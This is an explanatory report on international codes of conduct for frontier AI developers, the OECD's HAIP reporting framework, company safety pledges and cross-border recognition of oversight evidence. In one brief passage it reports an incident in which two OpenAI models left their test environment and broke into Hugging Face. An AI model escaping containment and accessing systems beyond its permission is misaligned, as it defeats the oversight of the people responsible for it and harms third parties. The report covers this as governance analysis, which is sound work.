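# International codes of conduct for advanced AI developers and the recognition of oversight evidence across borders

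## What codes of conduct, oversight evidence and recognition are

A code of conduct for AI developers is a published list of actions that governments ask developers to take or that developers agree to take. The code itself carries no legal penalty for failing to take them. The best-known international code is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023. It addresses frontier developers, the companies and other bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The G7 governments want these developers to test models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on those models and share information about incidents. This work produces oversight evidence, which is material that outsiders can use to judge a developer's safety practice.

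A developer may train and test a model in one country, then sell access to it over the internet in dozens of others. Each of those countries has an interest in whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, and some have their own law on the subject. The EU's AI Act covers developers outside the EU if they offer AI systems on the European market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But the people who ran the tests may work for a company in California or a government institute in London, under rules the EU did not write. A regulator elsewhere can repeat the tests if the developer grants access and the regulator has staff who know how. Otherwise it has to decide how much to rely on the foreign report.

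A few bodies come up often in this subject. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the EU also takes part (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, advises the G7 on how to monitor the code. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes (some now called security institutes), public bodies that test models and study how to test them, and an international network links these institutes. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does some of the same work but also enforces a law. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways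 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

How closely national AI safety organisations will work together is a political question. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has called for them to cooperate more closely, while acknowledging that the US government opposes international regulation.

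### Codes, laws, standards and frameworks

People use the word "code" for documents that differ widely in how binding they are, and several related kinds of document look much like codes. The clearest distinction is between what a developer must do and what it may choose to do. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the treaty that limits the use of product rules to keep out imports, defines a "technical regulation" as a document with which compliance is mandatory and a "standard" as one with which compliance is voluntary.

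A standard and a code of conduct are both optional, but they serve different purposes. A recognised body approves a standard, whose rules are meant for common and repeated use. In practice, this means a laboratory can check a product against them. The Hiroshima code is looser. Its first action is to take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, which no laboratory could certify. The G7 governments describe the code as "voluntary guidance" and add that different jurisdictions may implement it in their own ways, so two countries can both follow it and end up with quite different evidence.

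A company's own safety framework is narrower still. The developer writes it about itself, setting out, for example, which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and can usually rewrite it. A framework can also operate under a code. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), each developer under the European code has a Safety and Security Framework, in which it must state who in the company holds each of four responsibilities for risk, from oversight to assurance.

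That European document is a code of practice. Its name is confusingly similar to "code of conduct", but it is tied to a law, whereas a developer that ignores the Hiroshima code breaks no rule. The European Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that declines to sign must still do everything the Act requires and prove compliance by some other method, which the Commission expects to be more burdensome.

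### Five kinds of oversight evidence

What a piece of evidence can prove depends a good deal on who produced it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations maintain for product testing, classifies checkers by their interest in the outcome. A first party provides what is being examined. A second party has a user's interest in it, and this category includes regulators who protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls counts as a first party. Conformity assessment is the legal term for showing, by test, inspection or certificate, that a product or process meets a set requirement. The term does not yet fit AI well, because it depends on having a requirement precise enough to meet.

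A self-report is the developer's own account of its models and practices, such as the transparency report that the Hiroshima code calls for with every significant new release. A self-report records what the company claimed and when, so a regulator or a journalist can later hold the company to it, but it cannot show that the claim is true. Public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it seldom lets readers tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

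Technical documentation also comes from the developer but is more detailed. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI, uses "documentation" for information that a developer records for outsiders, who may be regulators, companies building on the model or the general public. Usually only regulators see the more sensitive parts. An inspector can use the record of datasets, design decisions and test procedures to trace how the developer reached a decision and to catch contradictions with its public statements. But because the developer writes the record, it can be false even when it looks complete, and a complete record can still describe a dangerous model.

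An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers, outside companies and government institutes all run evaluations. Whoever runs the test holds the full result, and the public usually gets a summary at most. It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A tester who gets a model to write working attack code has shown that it can, but a failed attempt may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester had too little time, weak prompts or a version with its safeguards switched on. Either result applies to one version of the model under one procedure, and any wider claim needs further argument.

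In a third-party audit, someone independent of the developer examines the developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. An audit can cover things that testing a model can't reveal, such as who has the authority to stop a release or how well the company guards its models against theft. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to model internals, governance records and staff. The full report would go to the company's board and executives and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

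How much an audit proves depends on that access. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI models, so they have a stake in there being more audits, but the paper places the best current practice at the lowest of the four levels of assurance it defines. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An accurate audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it.

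Testers and auditors also need to be checked. Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a tester or auditor is competent to do a given job. It matters a lot to a foreign regulator, who has probably never met the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the field create an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors.

An incident notice is a report, normally written by the developer, that something went wrong. It should go to a regulator first, but does not always. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was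 questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

A notice of a failure is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often. An absence of notices may only mean that nobody looked for failures or reported them. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which gives it at least one source of information about problems besides the developer.

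### Recognition, and three things it is easy to confuse

Recognition covers any arrangement by which one jurisdiction gives weight to oversight evidence produced in another. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts tests or certificates from approved bodies on the other side. Under equivalence, a jurisdiction decides that a foreign rule achieves the same aim as its own, so meeting the foreign rule counts as meeting the domestic one. Reliance is the most cautious form, in which a regulator uses a foreign report to inform its own decision. An evaluation report is portable if a regulator in another jurisdiction can understand and use it without repeating the test.

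Similar rules, comparable evidence and accepted evidence are different things, though discussions of international AI rules often confuse them. Similarity depends on the legal texts, comparability on the measurements, and acceptance on a decision by some authority. Suppose that two countries have similar rules requiring developers to test, before release, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If one country's testers leave the model's safeguards on and the other's switch them off, the two results are not comparable. If both switch the safeguards off and use the same questions, the results may be comparable, but one country may still not accept the other's because its law gives legal effect only to tests by its own bodies.

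Howell and Ifayemi make part of this distinction when they separate "policy interoperability" (how well the provisions of different frameworks align) from "institutional interoperability" (how well the institutions' functions align). They place mutual recognition under the second. The WTO treaty also covers rules and results in separate clauses. Its members must give "positive consideration" to treating each other's differing regulations as equivalent. They must also accept the results of foreign conformity assessment whenever possible, even if the procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. The treaty excludes services, so it may not cover an AI model that customers use over the internet.

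A country can align its rules with another jurisdiction's and still lose recognition of its certificates, as Switzerland did with medical devices. From 2001 it regulated them in the same way as the EU, and the two sides came to accept each other's certificates under a mutual recognition agreement. A stricter EU regulation became fully applicable on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had revised its own law to keep the two equivalent (Swissmedic, *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021*, 2021), but the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates that day, including those already issued.

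The European Commission would not fully update the agreement until Switzerland settled a much wider treaty, under negotiation since 2014, that covered dispute settlement, state aid and the continuing adoption of EU rules. The Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) contains no complaint about Swiss testing. The Commission called the matter a "level playing field issue", and its position had some logic, because recognition had given Swiss firms access to the EU market and the EU wanted Switzerland to accept the obligations that go with access. Switzerland continued to admit medical devices with EU certificates, so only one side now accepted the other's certificates, even though their laws were nearly identical.

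The EU and Switzerland have not yet restored recognition for devices. The European Parliament approved a new package of EU–Swiss agreements by 584 votes to 13 on 25 November 2026 (Le News, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*, 2026), and the legal publisher Chambers (2026) links the package to a possible return of that recognition. The Swiss parliament is still debating the package, and a referendum looks inevitable.

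The EU and the US have separate laws and inspection procedures for making medicines safely, yet each accepts the other's inspections of drug factories. The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) states that the two sides' procedures need not be identical. Their systems must be comparable enough for an inspection report to show whether a factory meets the requirements. Accepting a report means "to rely on the factual findings" in it, which is closer to reliance than the name "mutual recognition" suggests. Either side may refuse a particular report if it gives reasons, and may still send its own inspectors.

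That acceptance took a long time to build. The two sides signed a first version in 1998 but never fully put it into practice, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Under the 2017 text, the US Food and Drug Administration assessed EU countries' national authorities one at a time. It finished the assessments for human medicines in July 2019, with Slovakia's, and those for veterinary medicines only in May 2026.

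## What the Hiroshima code of conduct asks and what its reports show

The EU and the US can use each other's drug inspections because each has written requirements that an inspector can check a factory against. The Hiroshima code gives AI regulators much less to check. Its eight pages consist mainly of eleven actions, and only a few of these would produce a document or test result that a foreign regulator could ask for by name.

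Near the start of the code, the G7 governments call on developers to act "in line with a risk-based approach" and in a manner "commensurate to the risks". These phrases affect the rest of the code and mean that developers should do more where the danger is greater. That is reasonable, since a model that only generates pictures hardly needs a test for bioweapons advice. But the code contains no scale for measuring danger, so each developer decides how risky its own model is and how much work that risk requires. The code uses "appropriate" and its variants more than 30 times and contains no deadline or pass mark.

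The code's preamble comes nearest to a prohibition by ruling out systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it gives no threshold for "substantial". Companies came closer to setting thresholds in the commitments they made in Seoul in 2024.

### The eleven actions

Action 1, the longest, covers testing. A developer that follows it tests its models at several points, especially before release, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. Some of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a malicious user would. The developer tests in a secure environment, fixes the problems it finds, and keeps records that make its datasets, processes and decisions traceable. This work should produce test reports and technical documentation.

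The most specific part of action 1 is a list of seven risks. It includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and harm to health or safety, for instance through interference with critical infrastructure. It also has broader entries on discrimination and threats to democracy, and one on an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city. A regulator could ask for test results on each risk, but developers commit only to "devote attention" to them "as appropriate". A company that spent three months testing with outside biologists and one that spent an afternoon trying a list of prompts could both say they had followed action 1.

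Under Action 2, developers should monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and deal with them. The G7 governments encourage developers to pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws and to keep "appropriate documentation" of reported incidents. The rules of a bounty scheme are usually public, so anyone can check that one exists. A regulator would learn far more from the incident log, but companies keep it internal, and the code does not define an incident.

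Action 3 has some of the most precise wording in the code. Developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases", with details of the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming. An outsider can check whether a report exists for a given model and whether it covers these four topics. But "significant" is open to argument, and there is no template for the report, so a developer could give its red-team results in one sentence or in a hundred pages.

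Under action 4, developers share information with each other, governments and researchers, such as evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. This action could be the most useful to a foreign regulator, because it covers material that developers don't normally publish. But it is very loosely worded. Developers should share with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", with no named authority or time limit. Benifei complained that the EU learned from a blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The complaint may be fair, but it would be hard to show from the text of action 4 that OpenAI had done anything wrong. Reporting must also "safeguard intellectual property rights", which gives developers grounds to withhold information.

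The next two actions concern how the company runs itself. Under action 5, it writes and discloses a risk management policy, keeps it up to date and trains its staff in it. The public can read the policy, but only an insider or an auditor can find out whether anyone follows it. Action 6 covers security, particularly that of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The text is fairly concrete here. The developer limits access to the weights, has a process for handling vulnerabilities and runs a programme to detect insider threats. An auditor could confirm that each of these measures exists, but how strong they need to be depends on "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", and a company can't publish much of the evidence without helping attackers.

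Action 7 asks developers to put watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated content "where technically feasible". The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to provide a tool for checking the mark. Outsiders can test compliance by generating a picture and looking for the mark. Action 11 covers training data, privacy and copyright. A developer that followed it would have records of where its data came from and tests of whether the model reveals personal information, but the word "appropriate" appears in all but one of the action's sentences.

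Actions 8, 9 and 10 are to research safety, work on problems such as climate change and health, and help with international technical standards. Evidence of this work would be budgets, published papers and seats on standards committees, none of which shows whether a particular model is dangerous. Action 10 could matter more in the long run, because it also covers standards for developers' testing methods.

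### How the reporting framework works

When the G7 governments published the code, they promised to develop tools for monitoring it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, they asked the OECD to find suitable ones, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The framework is a voluntary questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. People in the field call it the HAIP framework, after the Hiroshima AI Process.

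The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD (2025) posted a sample form with placeholder answers that shows the wording. Eight questions are about identifying risks, eight about managing them and keeping systems secure, five about public reporting, eight about governance and incidents, and two about marking AI content. The rest are about safety research and wider benefits to society. Some of the 39 combine several questions. One item in the first section covers whether the company uses risk metrics, whether outsiders can easily report vulnerabilities and whether it rewards people who do, so a company could write at length about one of these and skip the others.

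The form mostly covers the company's practices. In the section on public reporting, for example, a developer states whether it publishes documentation on its systems and which kinds of information that documentation includes, but it doesn't have to enter the test results. A regulator who wants to know how a particular model did on a hacking test has to look elsewhere, usually in the developer's own documents.

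Any organisation may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The code is addressed to developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the reporting framework is also open to organisations that don't train frontier models. As Bogen, Kerry and colleagues explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. This definition covers nearly all AI, and organisations that only use such systems may report too.

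According to the FAQ of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. Because the OECD posts every report in full, it tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary data. The reports are therefore unlikely to include the details that a regulator would most want about a dangerous capability.

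The OECD's staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form appear on a public list called the HAIP Brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if its report proves inaccurate or its conduct doesn't match the report. Since nobody at the OECD checks for this, a journalist, a rival or a whistleblower would probably have to find the discrepancy. The only provision in the rules for closer scrutiny is that the OECD may ask for supporting information, which it will not publish.

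Japan and the other G7 countries have recruited further governments through the HAIP Friends Group. By January 2026 the group had 57 countries and one region as members, and its Partners' Community had 27 international organisations and companies, according to Bogen and colleagues. The group adopted an action plan for 2026 at a meeting in Tokyo on 16 March, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society member of the Partners' Community. Members support the principles behind the code, but a government that wanted to give a HAIP report some weight under its own law would still have to decide how much, because the OECD has not certified the reports.

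### The first round of reports

The OECD had published 19 reports by the beginning of May 2025. Its September 2025 analysis covers 20, and Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 available by late November. The total reached 25 by the end of the year and, according to CAIDP, was still 25 on 4 May 2026. So only six more organisations reported in the twelve months after the first batch, although the eligible countries are home to most of the world's large AI companies outside China.

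Nine of the 24 organizations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. By a generous count, five train models at or near the frontier: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. It does include Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, whose report was 14 pages long, compared with 10 for Anthropic's.

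Three groups of researchers have studied this round using different material. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* reviews 20 submissions section by section. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, a University of Tokyo working paper by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations, mostly Japanese companies plus four American ones, and on a meeting with a wider group in Tokyo in June 2025. Bogen and colleagues read the 24 submissions, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and interviewed some of the people involved. They also ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and deliberately sought out people who had not submitted a report. Researchers were the largest group of respondents, so the survey is better evidence of how outsiders see the framework than of how developers do.

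The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises what companies claim to do, and notes that larger technology firms tend to focus on risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers often publish documents about each model, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose this information in contracts, where a foreign regulator won't see it. Larger firms were trying out watermarks, but few organisations had adopted them.

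Some of these findings may well be true but are too uniform to help readers much in telling which companies are careful. For example, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports, every participant had "multi-layered strategies" for managing AI risk.

The Tokyo interviews help explain why the reports differ so much in other ways. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's blog, describes five audiences that different companies had in mind: international bodies, their own regulators, their business customers, the general public and their own employees. A company writing for customers wants to settle who is responsible for what. One writing for the public, which may include students looking for a job, wants to use plain language and make a good impression. Several interviewees had not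 been told whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy, and were unsure which to do.

### Whether the reports make developers comparable

The OECD launched the framework to "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures". It has improved transparency somewhat, since the reports gather a good deal of scattered information in one place, but the case that it has made the measures easier to compare is much weaker.

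The reports are hard to compare because they don't all cover the same kind of thing. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 organisations described company-wide practice, 10 mixed this with material on specific models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as users of other people's AI, and the rest were somewhere in between. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

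Even the frontier developers' reports are hard to compare, though these companies all do similar work and have staff who could fill in the form properly. Microsoft's report was 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28, Amazon's 23 and Anthropic's 10. Length is a poor guide to quality, and a short report can point to long documents elsewhere, but the content differed too. Bogen and colleagues found that some developers of foundation models wrote at length about governance but stayed vague about how their policies work in practice, while others gave short, uniform answers and links. They suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which also have the capacity to say more, may be giving less detail than others.

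About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links, and sometimes gave a link instead of an answer. A developer's own report on a model will often contain test results that the HAIP form leaves out, so a regulator may be better off with the link. But companies edit their web pages. If a linked safety policy changes in June, the April report changes with it, and nobody can tell from the OECD's site what the company claimed in April.

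The reports also contain very few numbers. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark score. Most did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. The companies are only partly to blame, because many of the questions amounted to "does your organisation do X?" and could be answered with a simple yes.

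The sample form includes the question "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" Suppose a developer answers, "Our expert teams test every model before release. Their findings inform our safeguards, and senior leaders review the results." This could be true of any company in the industry, however careful or careless, so a foreign regulator couldn't use it to judge how well the developer manages risk.

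A second invented answer would be more useful: "In March we tested version 4.1 with its safeguards off, on 140 laboratory questions that outside virologists had written. It answered 61% correctly. Our policy requires extra safeguards above 50%, so we delayed release by five weeks and added a filter. The filter then stopped 1,912 of 2,000 harmful requests. An outside laboratory, which we name below, repeated both tests." The regulator now knows which version the company tested, under what conditions, and that the result changed a decision. It can ask for the 140 questions, call the laboratory, and ask about the 88 harmful requests that the filter missed.

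The second answer is still a self-report, but it contains claims that someone could investigate. It also doesn't need to include anything confidential, as long as the virologists' questions stay private.

Defenders of the framework can reasonably reply that its loose format let in small firms, telecoms operators and consultancies that a stricter form might have put off. Bogen and colleagues accept that a single rigid format would have been irrelevant or misleading for some of them. Many of the companies in the Tokyo interviews also said that preparing the report, which required several departments to agree on terms and responsibilities, was as valuable to them as publishing it. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents the framework as both a transparency tool and a way to build capacity inside companies.

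The internal benefits are probably real, although the evidence consists of volunteers describing their own experience, and companies that gained nothing had less reason to take part. They are also of limited help to a regulator abroad, who can't see them. The variety of participants is valuable if the aim is to spread good habits through the whole industry, but a regulator trying to judge a frontier model would find five detailed reports in the same format more useful than reports from the school and the consultancies.

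Incentives are part of the problem. At the Tokyo meeting the researchers showed a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and lead to reporting for show. That is plausible, because a company that admits to a weakness could score lower than one that keeps quiet. But Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practice. Without comparison, a company with strong safeguards gets little credit for them, so it has less reason to report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

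The reports could be made easier to compare without ranking the companies. Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of structured and open questions, separate guidance for developers and users, more numbers, and answers written out in the form itself. They also want each report to show which parts an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what findings. This last change would probably help foreign regulators most, because they could concentrate on the parts backed only by the company's word.

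### Version 2.0 and its first results

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It kept the seven themes, but several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. Model developers, application developers and deployers can focus on the questions that fit their role. According to the OECD (2026), the form also links to an OECD catalogue of tools and metrics and covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of how large companies report on AI risks, adds that version 2.0 includes explicit questions on systemic risk, with indicative thresholds.

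These changes address some complaints about the first round. Dividing questions by role should reduce the confusion over whether to answer as a developer or a user, and tick-boxes make vague answers easier to spot. The changes don't address verification. *Unmitigated?* also points out that a company could describe its process for managing AI risk without naming any of the risks it faces or what it does about them.

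By the time of the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis. It received 31 between June and September, more than in all of 2025 but well short of the number of pledges. The OECD has not yet published the full analysis. In November, *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post on the 31 reports, gave a later cut-off of 15 January 2027 for inclusion in the analysis.

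Two blog posts have appeared so far, both written in their authors' own names. The second, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, came out on 1 December and shows the kind of information the new format can provide. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they include agents in their risk management across a system's life. Only eight describe looking beyond the model to the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to.

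Compiling this count from the first version would have taken a lot of guesswork. The figure of eight is useful because an agent's danger depends heavily on what it can reach. A regulator might reasonably ask the other 18 why they didn't mention this work, though some may do it without having written it down.

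## What developers have pledged to governments, and how far they keep it

Any company can claim to follow the Hiroshima code, and one that never mentions it breaks no promise. Since 2023, the largest developers have committed themselves more directly by signing a series of short pledges, usually with ministers or a head of state present.

Four of these pledges cover frontier models and are still current. Companies signed one in Seoul in May 2024 and the other three between 29 September and early December 2026. One of those three is a purely American accord with President Trump, but its six signatories supply models to most of the world, so regulators in other countries also have good reason to care whether the companies keep it.

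### What the companies promised

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* from the Seoul summit, each signatory decides in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose that level, and monitors how close its models come to it. It promises not to develop or release a model if it can't keep the risk below that level. The company sets this out in a public safety framework. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organisations that agreed to the commitments, with frameworks due at the summit in France in February 2025.

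The promise not to develop a model is stronger than anything in the Hiroshima code. But each company chooses its own threshold, taking advice from its home government only "as appropriate", so a reckless company could keep the promise by setting its threshold high enough.

The American pledge, formally the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, is mainly about controls and audits. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which sets out four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and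 an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

This structure is sensible because a failure has to get past several groups of people before it does harm. But the accord sets no level of danger above which a company must not release a model. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works perfectly and has revealed a very dangerous model, and the company could still release the model without breaking the accord.

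The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Governments and companies signed it, and it covers shared evaluation methods, responsibility for harm, and warnings about incidents.

The Dumfries House Principles are the newest and vaguest of the four. King Charles III invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiation followed. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with UK–US relations, drafted the text. Under its ten principles, developers will protect the environment, keep humans in control and build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are.

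The table compares the four. The Dumfries column follows LaCasse's account, so "not mentioned" there means that LaCasse reports no such promise.

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | US accord (29 September 2026) | Paris Call (9 November 2026) | Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk thresholds** | Each company sets its own | None | No shared threshold; safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities | Not mentioned |
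| **Outside evaluation** | Company considers outside results "as appropriate" | Independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls | Company supports it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Not mentioned |
| **Publication** | Safety framework, minus sensitive details | None | Non-sensitive findings, in a standard format | "Transparent by design" |
| **Incident sharing** | General aim of sharing information | None in the text | Signatories "recognize the value" of timely sharing | Not mentioned |
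| **Shutdown** | No development or release if the risk stays above the threshold | None | Mechanisms to shut down models within the company's control | Humans stay in control; no mechanism mentioned |
| **Board oversight** | Internal accountability, no board committee | Independent board committee | "Independent oversight", form left open | Not mentioned |
| **Deadlines** | Framework by February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added on 3 December | None | Not mentioned |
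| **Signatories** | 16 companies in May 2024, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (29 September) | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch government's list of 10 November | Include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI (4 December) |

### Who signed which pledge

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies known to have signed all four agreements, which are the Seoul commitments, the US accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles. Google signed the Seoul commitments and the US accord and joined the Dumfries House Principles, but had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November. Meta and xAI signed the Seoul commitments and the US accord but not the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call and joined the Dumfries House Principles, but is not part of the US accord. Mistral AI, the French developer, signed the Seoul commitments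 and the Paris Call. Amazon signed the Seoul commitments but neither the US accord nor the Paris Call.

Any list of the Paris Call's signatories needs a date, because the Call is open to further signatures and early lists differ. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The nine companies it lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published later the same day, omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. Neither list includes the US or China, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

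Because of these gaps, a regulator who wants the same evidence from every large developer can't get it by combining the pledges. Norway's government can remind OpenAI and Anthropic that they promised to publish findings in a standard format, but it has no such promise from Google or Meta, whose models Norwegians also use. Washington has a promise from Google and Meta to hire outside auditors, but not from Microsoft or Mistral.

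### What the Paris Call would need before it could work

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) is the pledge most directly concerned with cross-border evidence. Its signatories describe the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork for cooperation, and make three sets of commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and warning. Most of these depend on documents or institutions that do not yet exist.

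**Evaluation.** The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format", so that readers can compare them. The standardized format addresses one of the main weaknesses of the HAIP reports, which are hard to compare because they contain few numbers and describe different things.

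The signatories have not named anyone to draft the format or set a date for it. A useful record would include at least the model's version, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it could use, how many attempts it had, how long the testers worked and who employed them. The OECD took almost 16 months to get from the first version of its questionnaire to the second, and that questionnaire covers company practices, which are easier to describe than test results.

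The signatories also need a rule for what counts as sensitive. Foreign regulators most want to see results on weapons and hacking, which developers have the best reasons to withhold. A developer could also call a result sensitive because it is embarrassing. Publishing the date, model and subject of every evaluation, even when the results stay secret, would partly address this, because regulators would at least know what to ask for. It is also unclear whose evaluations the signatories mean by "our", since governments and companies both signed and both run evaluations.

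The Call's signatories plan to share material in a repository that anyone can use. It "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. This may be the Call's most valuable idea for a small country without its own testing institute, because its officials could see how others test models and borrow their tools.

The repository would need a host, a budget and a record of changes, so that a developer couldn't quietly replace an old result. Good tests also often have to stay private. A model trained on published test questions can score well because it has seen the answers, and a detailed protocol for attacking a model's safeguards is useful to attackers too. The repository would therefore probably need a restricted section for governments and approved testers, which is harder to set up than a public website. The Call mentions the international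 network of AI safety institutes as able to help make results comparable. The network would be an obvious host, but the Call does not propose it as one.

In the Call's strongest sentence, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Those authorities would oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators.

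An authority can "recognize" a standard that somebody else has written, such as an international standards body or another government, and this can save work across borders. Sierra Leone, for instance, could recognize a British standard without building an institute to write its own. If each authority had to "establish" its own standard instead, a developer that sells in 40 countries could face 40 sets of rules.

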